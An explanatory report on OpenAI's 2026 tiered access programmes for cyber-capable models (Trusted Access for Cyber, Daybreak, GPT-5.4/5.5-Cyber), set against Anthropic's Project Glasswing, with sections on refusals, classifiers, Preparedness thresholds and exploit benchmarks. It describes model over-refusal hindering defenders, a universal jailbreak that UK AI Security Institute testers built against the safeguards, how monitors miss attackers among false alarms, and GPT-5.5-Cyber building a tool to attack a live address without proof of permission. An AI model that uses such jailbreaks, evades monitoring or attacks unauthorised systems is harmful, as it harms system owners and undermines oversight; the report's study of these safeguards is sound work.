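# OpenAI's Daybreak expansion of August 2026 and tiered access to cyber-capable AI models

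## Why AI companies restrict cyber requests, and how access tiers work

On 10 August 2026, OpenAI divided its cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, into two access tiers for approved security workers. Daybreak Blue offers OpenAI's general-purpose models with fewer blocks on defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers models trained for security research, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, released the same day. OpenAI said in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that it made the change because attackers will increasingly use AI at great speed and scale and defenders have little time left to prepare.

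When anyone else makes the same requests, OpenAI's systems turn many of them down.

### One request, two users

The tiers grew out of Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC), a scheme OpenAI began in February 2026. The announcement, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), uses the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" to illustrate the difficulty.

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner never intended. If the maintainer of a small library for reading image files asks a model to find its vulnerabilities, the maintainer can check and repair the flaws the model lists, and users can install the new version. If a flaw is in somebody else's component, the maintainer reports it privately and gives the other side time to fix it, a practice called coordinated disclosure. But because the library is open source, a criminal can download it, claim it as their own,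 and make the same request. The model has no way to check that claim, so the criminal gets the same list and can use it against everyone who runs the library and has not yet heard of the flaws.

A request that serves defenders and attackers equally well is called dual-use. Finding flaws is the mildest case. Security workers also need exploits, which are working code or steps that take advantage of a flaw. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) points out that exploits help defenders judge how serious a flaw is, decide what to patch first and check whether a protection holds. But a model's ability to produce exploits also lowers the expertise an attacker needs, and this is the effect that worries the companies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" in its definition of cyber-offence risk.

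Refusing every ambiguous request also hinders defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on AI access for cyber defenders, argues that restrictions cannot fully keep such capabilities from adversaries, who may turn to open models just behind the best ones, steal an advanced model or build their own. If only defenders go without, attackers gain an advantage. This argument is strongest for well-funded attackers such as intelligence services. A person with little skill and no team may give up after a refusal, so blanket restrictions probably do some good against that group.

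### Two places where a request can stop

A refusal, in the strict sense, comes from the model itself. After a model has learned its general abilities, the developer trains it further to decline certain requests, so it tends to decline them wherever it is used. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the model OpenAI offered when TAC began, the company gave stealing credentials as an example of such a request.

System-level safeguards operate outside the model. They are mostly classifiers, programs trained to recognize signs of misuse, which screen users' requests and the model's answers. They can block an exchange even when the model does not refuse. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also added classifiers that read the model's internal activity as it works. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also lists a slower check, "offline detection and threat disruption", which cannot stop the first bad request but can catch a pattern of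 them.

OpenAI relaxes classifiers and trained refusals in different ways. It can lift classifiers for an approved account without changing the model, as it does in Daybreak Blue. The trained refusals remain, so GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model in that tier, still declines some requests. OpenAI's example is penetration testing (an authorized attempt to break in) on live systems. To reduce these refusals, OpenAI trained a more cyber-permissive model, which refuses fewer security requests than the general model it is based on. Daybreak Red therefore has its own models.

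*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes a weakness that both kinds of block share. Models and classifiers respond to context, but nearly all of it comes from the user. If a user claims to be a hospital's security officer, they cannot verify it from the text alone. Better training can help them interpret the claim but does not make it more trustworthy, so the developer still refuses some honest people and helps some dishonest ones.

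### Judging who asks as well as what they ask

Tiered access uses information from outside the conversation. In Wybitul's version, the developer sorts sensitive material into categories by risk, then decides what proof a user must give for each. The system refuses grey-area requests by default. When an answer falls into a restricted category, the system checks whether the user has the required credentials, and it can respond with anything from extra logging to a full refusal.

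Wybitul's best argument for the scheme is that no honest user ends up worse off if the developer asks for verification only where it would otherwise have refused. Users can either prove who they are or accept the refusal they would have got anyway. Safety need not suffer either, but this depends on the checks deterring nearly all adversaries.

In August 2026, OpenAI's checks were identity verification, account security, monitoring, approved-use restrictions and legal attestations. Identity verification ties an account to a real person or organization, so the company can trace misuse and keep banned users from returning under new names. Basic verification is cheap; Wybitul put the one-time cost of commercial ID checks at under $2 per user. Account security matters because a thief who takes over a vetted researcher's login also gains the researcher's permissions.

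Proof of authorization concerns whether a user has permission to test a particular system, which an identity check cannot establish. A penetration tester with a real name and a real employer may attack only the systems of clients who have agreed to it. OpenAI addresses this with approved-use limits and attestations, which are essentially formal promises. Because such promises do more to justify action after a violation than to prevent one, the company also monitors approved accounts and can revoke their access. TAC's original terms prohibited even trusted users from using the models to steal data, create or deploy malware, or run destructive or unauthorized tests.

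### Where the idea came from

The general scheme is several years older than Daybreak. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that developers should consider options between publishing an AI system and keeping it secret. They could let people use it through a cloud service that allows some uses and not others. Shevlane distinguished controls built into the software from "procedural" ones, such as vetting users and turning some away. An early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users could access only through the company's interface.

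Tiers of this kind suit models that stay on the developer's servers, for the reasons Shevlane gave in arguing for cloud access. Someone who holds a copy of a model can retrain it to remove the restrictions, or pass it on, and the developer cannot recall it. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous or block a user who breaks the rules. Shevlane also considered the objection that this concentrates power in technology companies. Shevlane replied that governments could regulate developers, or that developers could hand access decisions to other bodies, though in Daybreak OpenAI controls access itself.

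By 2025 the proposals had become more specific. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sketches a permission check that applies only when a user tries to use a dual-use capability, though it calls access control in AI "still an emerging area". *Asymmetry by Design* applied the idea to cybersecurity and called it "differential access". Shevlane had mainly wanted to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them; differential access also aims to give defenders a lead. The report describes three approaches: promoting access to low-risk capabilities, managing access to riskier ones, and denying access by default to the highest-risk ones. One of its sample schemes would give large numbers of vetted security researchers expanded but monitored access to dual-use functions such as exploit generation. TAC, which followed eight months later,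 looked very similar to this scheme.

The proposals also warn about who gets left out. Wybitul notes that linking real names to requests risks surveillance and leaks, and that a certificate available in only some countries will exclude legitimate researchers elsewhere. *Asymmetry by Design* notes that many operators of critical infrastructure matter a great deal to public safety but have little security expertise. It also recommends a baseline of security maturity before anyone receives advanced access, so the organizations most in need of help may find it hardest to qualify.

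### High and Critical

The *Preparedness Framework* sets out how OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities and decides which safeguards they call for. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, has two thresholds for cybersecurity. In it, a "hardened" target is a well-protected one, and a zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
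|---|---|---|
| High | It "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either because it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably hardened target, or because it can automatically find and exploit flaws that would be of practical use in an attack. | Meet the High standard for security controls; have High-standard safeguards against misuse before outside release, and against misaligned behaviour by the model before large-scale internal use. |
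| Critical | With tools, it finds zero-days and builds working exploits for them, at all severity levels and without human intervention, in many hardened critical systems; or it devises and executes new kinds of attack on hardened targets, start to finish, from only a high-level goal. | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. |

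High means more and faster attacks of a familiar kind, while Critical means an unprecedented threat. A model is Critical if it meets either condition in the Critical row. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

Under the framework, OpenAI bases the rating on tests of a version of the model that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. Moving a user to another access tier therefore changes the safeguards between that user and the capability, but not the model's rating. To show that it has dealt with malicious users, OpenAI can rely on one or more of three claims: that users cannot draw out the dangerous capability, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that the people with access will not misuse it. The third claim, which OpenAI calls "trust-based access", allows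 the company to lower refusals for a vetted group and stay within the rules.

The claim about trust-based access is also the least tested. The framework suggests testing refusals through attacks by expert testers, public bounties and benchmarks. For trust-based access, it suggests only widening the group step by step and watching for abuse. These are examples and OpenAI may do more, but the difference suggests that a judgement about people is much harder to test than a block on a model.

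An outside critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that the document is too vague about the level of assurance to be much of a commitment. It also raises moderate concerns about the cyber thresholds in particular and notes that OpenAI had not worked out its response to Critical capabilities. The last point proved correct. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, still described the revision as a plan, although the company already had preliminary evidence that its unreleased Astra model might meet the threshold. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical on 1 September, using the same two conditions as in version 2. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber were both rated High.

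### What the benchmarks measure

Three public benchmarks for AI agents (models that use tools and work through many steps on their own) cover different stages of turning a flaw into an attack.

CyberGym (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent, given the source code and a written description of a known flaw, can reproduce the flaw by producing an input that crashes the unpatched program but not the patched one. ExploitGym tests the next step, in which the agent receives an input that triggers a known flaw and has to turn it into an exploit that runs code without permission. ExploitBench (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome, with its normal defences switched on. It measures how far an agent gets through an ordered series of 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running code of its own choosing.

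Passing a benchmark task doesn't always show that an agent used the intended flaw. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, a November 2026 audit, Ding and Wu labelled the materials of 338 of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks as inconsistent, for instance because the description and the patch pointed to a different flaw from the one in the reference crash report. They also found that some agents passed by triggering another flaw that the patched version also fixed. ExploitGym uses a second AI agent to check whether the exploit used the intended flaw. ExploitBench checks each step with fixed tests instead of AI judges.

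Wang and colleagues ran their main ExploitGym experiments under trusted-access programmes with safeguards disabled, so the results show what the models can do for approved users rather than for the public. In their standard settings, all three benchmarks start from a known flaw. The first condition for Critical concerns undiscovered flaws, so OpenAI's case for rating Astra as Critical also drew on expert-led tests in which the model had to find new ones.

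## February to April 2026: Trusted Access for Cyber and GPT-5.4-Cyber

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing and running code. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, and TAC started as a pilot the same day.

OpenAI had been preparing for a few months. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), published on 10 December, it promised a tiered access programme and said it would plan as though each new model might reach the High level. Eight days later it released GPT-5.2-Codex, which did not reach that level. *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) described an invite-only trial for security professionals with a record of responsible disclosure and for organizations with a clear security purpose.

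### A High rating made as a precaution

The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, but could not rule it out.

OpenAI based the rating on three tests. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. CVE-Bench measures how consistently it can find and exploit real flaws in web applications. OpenAI's Cyber Range tests whether it can plan and complete a whole operation in a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2-Codex on the first test and scored slightly higher on the second, 90% against 87%. It improved most on the Cyber Range, passing 12 of 15 scenarios, up from 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. No earlier model had met OpenAI's threshold on all three tests.

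The results are weaker evidence than they may look. The model passed a scenario if it succeeded once in 16 attempts. The imitation networks also lacked the defences and monitoring of a hardened target, so the Cyber Range couldn't directly test one of the two ways a model can reach High, which is automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. OpenAI acknowledged this and called success on all three tests necessary but not sufficient.

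Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-5.3-Codex before release. The model solved 86% of Irregular's simulated network attacks but none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which require a model to carry a plan through many stages. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the High rating as "a conservative deployment posture", which seems fair.

OpenAI had another reason for caution, since GPT‑5.3‑Codex was the first model it had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities, according to its *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026). Paying ChatGPT users could use the model immediately for ordinary programming. But Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, reported that OpenAI was holding back full access through its API, which lets developers' own programs call the model, because that access would allow people to automate the model at scale.

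### How the February pilot worked

The High rating brought new safeguards for everybody, and these created much of the need for TAC. The system card sorts cyber requests into three classes:

- **Low-risk dual-use requests** have a legitimate or educational purpose, though somebody could misuse the answer. OpenAI trained the model to answer them in full.
- **High-risk dual-use requests** include complex exploitation, large-scale scanning and vulnerability research by an AI agent. The model was supposed to help as far as it could without giving the riskiest information.
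- **Harmful actions** include stealing credentials or producing working malware for use on other people's systems. The model was supposed to refuse.

Outside the model, a fast classifier picked out anything related to cybersecurity and passed it to a slower monitor, which decided the class. OpenAI tuned this system to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible and accepted that it would produce false alarms. On a test set of deliberately difficult cases, only 37% of the user prompts and 24% of the model responses that the monitor flagged belonged in the two riskier classes. The rates in everyday traffic could be quite different, but security workers' requests probably resemble the difficult cases more than most people's do.

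OpenAI's systems could reroute flagged requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user complained that the company was "locking people out" over false triggers and making them show ID to regain access to the model. This is only one user's complaint, but the monitor's error rates make it believable.

TAC offered three ways around these blocks. Individuals could verify their identity online with a photo of a government ID, which the verification company Persona processed. Businesses could ask their OpenAI representative for access for a whole team. Researchers who needed still more capable or permissive models could express interest in an invite-only programme.

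OpenAI gave every logged-in user monitored access to the advanced capabilities by default and required identity verification from those who used the high-risk functions frequently, so the individual check often came after use. This was more permissive than Wybitul's proposal, in which the system refuses grey-area requests until the user shows credentials. The system card is not entirely consistent about default access, since it also describes a monitor that blocks high-risk exchanges and a model trained to withhold some detail.

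Approved users could work on penetration testing, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, reverse engineering malware (taking it apart to see how it works), cryptographic research, and testing whether an intruder could evade detection systems. The bans on data theft, malware and unauthorized testing still applied. Users also could not exceed the permission a client had given. For example, a tester hired to examine a company's website could not move on to its payroll system, even if they called the extra work "research". Users who frequently sought help with harmful actions could lose their access.

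OpenAI did not expect the vetting to stop everyone. The system card lists the ways it might fail: a bad actor could pass the checks, the verification company could make a mistake, or a banned user could return under a new identity. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also found a way past the safeguards for ordinary users. In about ten hours, they developed a "universal jailbreak", a single method that works for many different requests. With up to 200 tries per request, it succeeded on about 78% of a set of prohibited requests. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable, mainly because such methods are hard to find and because it expected its monitoring to catch people who used them. OpenAI concedes in the card that the monitor's many false alarms make catching them harder, because reviewers have to find the real attackers among the honest users.

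OpenAI also set aside $10 million in API credits for using its models. It offered them through its Cybersecurity Grant Program, which began in 2023 with $1 million, to teams that had already found and fixed flaws in open-source software or critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first recipients in April: Socket and Semgrep, which work on securing the components developers use to build software, and Calif and Trail of Bits, which do vulnerability research.

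### The April expansion and GPT-5.4-Cyber

On 14 April, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it would expand TAC to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams responsible for critical software. It also added tiers. Individuals and enterprises could still apply through separate routes, and approval through either gave them access to existing models with fewer interruptions on dual-use work. Members willing to prove more about themselves could then request a higher tier. The highest tier gave access to a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber.

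The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model built specifically for defensive cybersecurity* reported that a few hundred users would get access first. "Thousands" was therefore a target for the programme, and far fewer people could use its most permissive model in April.

GPT-5.4-Cyber is a version of GPT-5.4, OpenAI's general model at the time, which the company also treated as High. OpenAI trained this version further to change two things. First, it refuses fewer requests. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), some of OpenAI's security partners had found that earlier models sometimes refused to answer their dual-use questions.

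Second, OpenAI added abilities for advanced defensive work, including the analysis of compiled programs. Programmers write source code and then compile it into machine instructions, which people mostly can't read. Companies that sell software usually ship only the compiled version. Suppose a hospital depends on a scanner whose manufacturer has gone out of business. The hospital has the program but not the source code, so its security team can't read the source code to find flaws. With a model that can work backwards from the machine instructions, the team can still look for vulnerabilities, or check whether a suspicious file is malware. An attacker could also use this ability to find vulnerabilities, which is a good reason to put it behind stricter checks.

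OpenAI warned that it might restrict the permissive models where it could not see how people were using them. Its main example was zero data retention, under which it does not keep a customer's requests or the model's answers. It had similar concerns about access through other companies' platforms, where it may know little about the user, the systems they are working on or their purpose.

The restriction follows from how trusted access works. Once OpenAI has removed many of the refusals, it relies more on noticing misuse, and some misuse only becomes visible over time. A request to analyse a program may look harmless unless the reviewer has records showing that the user spent a month making similar requests, all aimed at the products of a company that never hired them. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan from the end of April, describes this kind of later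 review as "a second line of defense" and says that OpenAI compares activity with intelligence about known attackers and compromised accounts.

This is a real drawback for some defenders. A security firm may be handling a client's unreleased code or details of an unpatched flaw, and it has good reason not to want copies on someone else's servers. Firms with the strictest confidentiality duties could well have the most trouble using the best tools.

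### "Who gets to defend themselves"

OpenAI justified the expansion in its April announcement by arguing that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It said access should depend on objective criteria, such as identity checks like those banks run on new customers, and that it wanted to automate more of the process over time. According to Axios, Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

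The action plan argues, much as *Asymmetry by Design* does, that attackers will get capable models anyway, so keeping the best systems to "a very small number of approved partners" wastes the period in which defenders could be ahead. The plan adds that criminals already use AI to write phishing messages, scout targets and develop malware, and don't need the most advanced models to do harm. Small organizations would lose most, because they run the same vulnerable software as large ones but have fewer people to fix it.

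It's a good argument for admitting many defenders, though it does less to show that OpenAI can admit them without making choices of its own. A document check can confirm an applicant's identity, but OpenAI still has to judge whether they are a serious defender and whether they need a model that will help write exploits.

In practice, somebody at OpenAI still had to make that judgement. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, pointed out that anyone who wanted the best tools had to fill in a separate Google Form after the self-service ID check. He wrote that this did not feel "particularly different" from Anthropic's approach, although OpenAI's announcement seemed designed to draw a contrast with it.

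OpenAI's other documents support Willison's point. The action plan ties the tiers to "trust, mission need, and defensive impact", and says OpenAI will give priority to companies whose work protects thousands or millions of other users, starting with the financial sector. Of the 17 participants that OpenAI named on 16 April, eight were banks or investment firms, including Goldman Sachs, Citi and BlackRock. A later OpenAI help page says that approval is "not automatic" and lists an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem as one factor. These are sensible ways to ration a risky tool, but they mean that OpenAI decides centrally who gets it.

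At an event in Washington on 21 April, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the company's approach would let more organizations, such as local water utilities, use advanced AI tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). But the action plan, published about a week later, says many small utilities, hospitals and school districts lack the capacity to run such models themselves. Their obstacle is a shortage of staff, which a fairer application process won't fix. OpenAI intended to reach them through intermediaries, such as security vendors and companies that manage security for others.

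Some evidence supports OpenAI. People with no corporate connections could use the individual ID route, which gave them something useful even if they never reached the top tier. A source told Axios that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial ones, at a time when OpenAI was briefing federal agencies and the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence). OpenAI had also said it would automate its decisions "over time", so the form may have been temporary. In April, though, the principle described the lower tiers much better than the highest one.

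### The rival approach: Project Glasswing

Anthropic had announced its own programme, Project Glasswing, a week earlier, on 7 April. The programme let selected organizations use its general-purpose model Claude Mythos Preview to secure their own software and the open-source software that others depend on. Anthropic considered the model too good at finding and exploiting flaws to release to the public.

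The case for restraint rested on the security flaws the model had already found. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that it had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, would have let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic reported both to the maintainers, who fixed them before the announcement.

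The press usually reported that about 40 organizations had access, but Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) later put the initial total at roughly 50. Anthropic had named 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and given access to "over 40 additional organizations" that build or maintain critical software. The lower figure probably leaves out the launch partners.

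| | OpenAI: GPT-5.4-Cyber | Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 14 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 |
| First users | A few hundred users; target for TAC as a whole of thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams | Roughly 50 organizations |
| Selection | Identity or enterprise check, then a separate application for the top tier | Chosen by Anthropic; open-source maintainers could apply through another programme |
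| Model | More permissive version of a model already available to the public | New general-purpose model with no public release |
| Financial support | $10 million in API credits, announced in February | Up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups |

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026) called OpenAI's rollout broader than Anthropic's. OpenAI did plan the broader rollout, but the numbers at launch are harder to compare because OpenAI counted users and Anthropic counted organizations. A single partner the size of Microsoft could have many engineers using Mythos Preview, so it isn't clear which model had more users in April. Both companies list Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks as members of their programmes.

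OpenAI and Anthropic were also withholding different things. The public could already use GPT-5.4, and OpenAI mostly reserved for its top tier a version that refused fewer requests and had some added skills. Anthropic reserved its whole model. If OpenAI approved an attacker by mistake, the attacker would get fewer refusals from a model whose general abilities were already publicly available, while the same mistake at Anthropic would give the attacker abilities that the company believed almost nobody else had. That difference alone could justify a shorter list at Anthropic, whatever one thinks about central decisions.

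OpenAI wrote in April that its safeguards were good enough to release its current general models broadly, and that it expected versions of those safeguards to be enough for the more powerful models coming soon. But it said that models trained to be permissive needed "more restrictive deployments". Its disagreement with Anthropic was therefore largely about whether a very capable general model could be released to the public with safeguards. Axios called OpenAI's answer a "dual-track approach", with a guarded model for most people and a permissive one for vetted defenders.

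Anthropic said it eventually wanted users to be able to deploy Mythos-class models safely at scale, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these safeguards first on a less capable model. When it released that model, Claude Opus 4.7, it invited security professionals whose work might trigger the blocks to join a Cyber Verification Program, ITPro reported. This approach was much closer to TAC because it combined a public model with safeguards and an application process for people with a legitimate need for fewer restrictions.

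Both companies soon widened access. On 7 May, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, and on 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organizations. In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a three-tier verification programme.

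## May and June 2026: GPT-5.5-Cyber and the launch of Daybreak

GPT-5.4-Cyber was OpenAI's newest permissive model for about three weeks. In late April the company released GPT-5.5, a general model, and on 7 May it began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders responsible for critical infrastructure. It launched Daybreak on 11 May. On 22 June it replaced the preview with a version trained to be better at security work as well as more permissive.

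### Three levels of access

The May announcement, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), sets out who could use what:

| Access level | Safeguards | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | General use, including ordinary programming |
| GPT-5.5 with TAC | Fewer blocks on verified defensive work | Secure code review, sorting vulnerability reports by urgency, malware analysis, detecting attacks, checking patches |
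| GPT-5.5-Cyber (limited preview) | Fewest refusals, with stronger verification and account controls | Authorized penetration testing and red teaming (imitating an attacker to test an organization's defences), and controlled tests of whether a flaw is exploitable |

OpenAI illustrated the levels with a critical flaw in a popular web framework. The framework's developers had already made the flaw public. In the example, a user asks for a proof of concept (a small working demonstration of the flaw) with an exploit and instructions.

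With the default GPT-5.5, either a safeguard flags the chat and points the user to TAC, or the model declines to write the exploit and offers something safer, such as a tool that checks whether a system runs an affected version. GPT-5.5 with TAC writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. A defender could use these to confirm that an update had fixed the vulnerability.

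The user then asks the model to try the exploit on a live system at a given web address. GPT-5.5 with TAC declines and offers to help the user check and update systems they own. GPT-5.5-Cyber complies and builds a tool for attacking the address. The successful break-in that OpenAI published was on the practice server, so the example shows that the model will comply with such a request but doesn't show an attack on a real site.

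Neither request contains evidence of permission, so an approved tester who typed the wrong company's address could presumably get the same help from GPT-5.5-Cyber.

The ExploitGym experiments give some idea of how much the default safeguards stopped. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 completed no exploits with OpenAI's filters on. In 88.2% of cases the filters blocked it before it used any tools, and in the rest it got no further than initial exploration. Under TAC, with the filters off, it succeeded on 120 of 898 tasks. But the researchers used their ordinary instructions for the filter test and made no special effort to disguise the requests, so the result doesn't show how well the filters would work against someone who did.

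The same experiments show why OpenAI trained more permissive models as well as lifting filters: GPT-5.4 still refused 36 tasks under TAC.

The purpose of the May preview was almost entirely to offer a more permissive model. OpenAI wrote that it did not intend the preview to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5 and did not expect it to do better on every cyber test. This was a narrower change than in April, when OpenAI had also given GPT-5.4-Cyber new abilities such as analysing compiled programs. A source told Axios that GPT-5.5-Cyber was roughly on par with Anthropic's Mythos Preview (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026). If so, most of that capability came from GPT-5.5, which anyone could use with the standard safeguards. OpenAI recommended that most defenders start with GPT-5.5 and TAC.

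To guard against stolen logins, OpenAI also required individual TAC members who used its most capable and permissive models to turn on Advanced Account Security from 1 June. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) explains that the setting, launched on 30 April, replaces passwords with passkeys or physical security keys, which resist phishing because they work only with the genuine site. It also turns off account recovery by email and text message, shortens login sessions and alerts the user to each new login. However, OpenAI's support staff cannot help a user who loses every key.

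Organizations could instead attest that their single sign-on system, through which employees log in to all their work tools, used phishing-resistant authentication. OpenAI thus relied on an organization's own statement for a protection that it enforced on individuals.

### What Daybreak added on 11 May

OpenAI used TAC to decide who could use which model. Daybreak combined it with a product, Codex Security, and with companies that would build OpenAI's models into their own security tools. OpenAI's help page calls TAC "the governance model for OpenAI Daybreak".

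Codex Security is an AI agent that looks for flaws in a customer's code and proposes repairs. OpenAI had first tested it privately in 2025 under the name Aardvark, and it opened a research preview to several groups of paying ChatGPT customers in March 2026. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* describes three stages. Suppose the customer runs an online shop:

1. The agent reads the shop's code and writes a threat model, which is a description of what the system does, what it trusts and where it is most exposed. The shop's staff can correct it.
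2. The agent searches for flaws and ranks them by the harm they could do to this particular shop. Where it can, it tries to reproduce them in an isolated environment, to weed out false alarms.
3. The agent proposes a patch that fits the surrounding code, and a person decides whether to use it.

If the staff lower the agent's severity rating for a finding, the agent can use the correction to refine its threat model for the next scan. OpenAI reported that during the private test, the rate of false positives fell by more than half and the rate of findings with exaggerated severity fell by more than 90%. It didn't give the starting rates, so we can't tell from these figures how many false alarms customers still received.

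OpenAI also invited organizations to request a scan of their software. Gizmodo's *Daybreak, OpenAI's Answer to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, Has Arrived* noted that the launch page opened with two buttons, "Request a vulnerability scan" and "Contact sales", and found it much more public-facing than Glasswing. Still, organizations had to wait for an answer, and The Next Web's *OpenAI launches Daybreak to take on Anthropic’s Mythos in cyber defence* (2026) described access as "tightly controlled at launch". It named eight partners that were integrating Daybreak into their work: Akamai, Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Oracle, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler.

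The launch did not change who could get which model. *Frontier AI for cyber defenders*, the OpenAI page that introduced Daybreak, repeats the three access levels from 7 May. According to OpenAI's help page, approval for TAC did not automatically include GPT-5.5-Cyber, and no contract or purchase could guarantee access to it.

The boundary between the levels was also a little unclear. The help page lists malware analysis both as suitable for GPT-5.5 with TAC and as one of the higher-risk tasks that call for more specialized access. This could matter to an applicant because the specialized model required stronger verification and possibly a separate approval.

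Daniel Alabi, who teaches electrical and computer engineering at the University of Illinois, said that GPT-5.5-Cyber seemed more useful for work with many steps, such as finding a bug, proposing a patch, running tests and trying again. The University of Illinois' *OpenAI's Daybreak Bets on Agentic Cyber Defense* (2026) quotes Alabi as saying that this mattered "more than benchmark gains".

Others doubted that better flaw-finding would do much to limit break-ins. In CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity*, Doug Merritt, the head of the cloud security company Aviatrix, argued that the damage from a breach depends on how far an intruder can move before anyone notices. Jared Atkinson of SpecterOps, another security company, made a similar point about the paths from a first foothold to critical systems. Both companies sell defences against that problem,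 but the point is fair, because someone who logs in with an employee's stolen password may not need a software flaw.

### The full GPT-5.5-Cyber

On 22 June, OpenAI released what it called the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, still only to a limited group. It had now trained the model for skill as well as permissiveness. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) gives the following scores:

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
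|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| ExploitGym | Turn a known flaw into an exploit that runs code without permission | 25.95% | 39.5% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Produce a working demonstration of a disclosed flaw in a browser engine or the Linux kernel | 63.1% | 69.8% |

The CyberGym result was the highest OpenAI had measured for a single model, but it is the least informative of the three. GPT-5.5 had already scored above 80%, which left little room to improve. The later audit by Ding and Wu also labelled more than a fifth of the benchmark's tasks as inconsistent. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes a similar problem with many of the tests first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview. The models scored close to the maximum on those tests, so some differences between them became clear only later, on ExploitGym and other newer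 benchmarks.

On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5-Cyber solved about 50% more tasks than GPT-5.5. This comparison is probably more reliable than either model's score alone, because the scores depend heavily on test conditions. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 solved about 13% of the tasks, roughly half of what OpenAI reported. They stopped each attempt after two hours, and GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of the tasks. A longer time limit could explain part of OpenAI's higher score, but its announcement doesn't give the test settings.

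Wang and colleagues also switched off standard protections, such as the random placement of a program's data in memory, for their main tests. With these protections on, GPT-5.5 solved 21 of the 120 tasks it had solved before. A score of 39.5% on ExploitGym therefore doesn't mean the model could exploit two in five flaws on a well-protected computer.

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses harder targets than CyberGym. It collects 344 known flaws from the Linux kernel and from the JavaScript engines behind Chrome and Firefox, each of which has millions of lines of code. It gives agents less help than many earlier benchmarks, leaving out the crash reports that can name the faulty function. GPT-5.5 solved 58% of the tasks in the researchers' own runs, a little below OpenAI's figure. Each task starts from a disclosed bug and instructions for triggering it, although OpenAI describes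 the benchmark as a test of "vulnerability discovery". The agents also found some new flaws, including an escape from Chrome's sandbox that Google fixed and paid a $20,000 bounty for.

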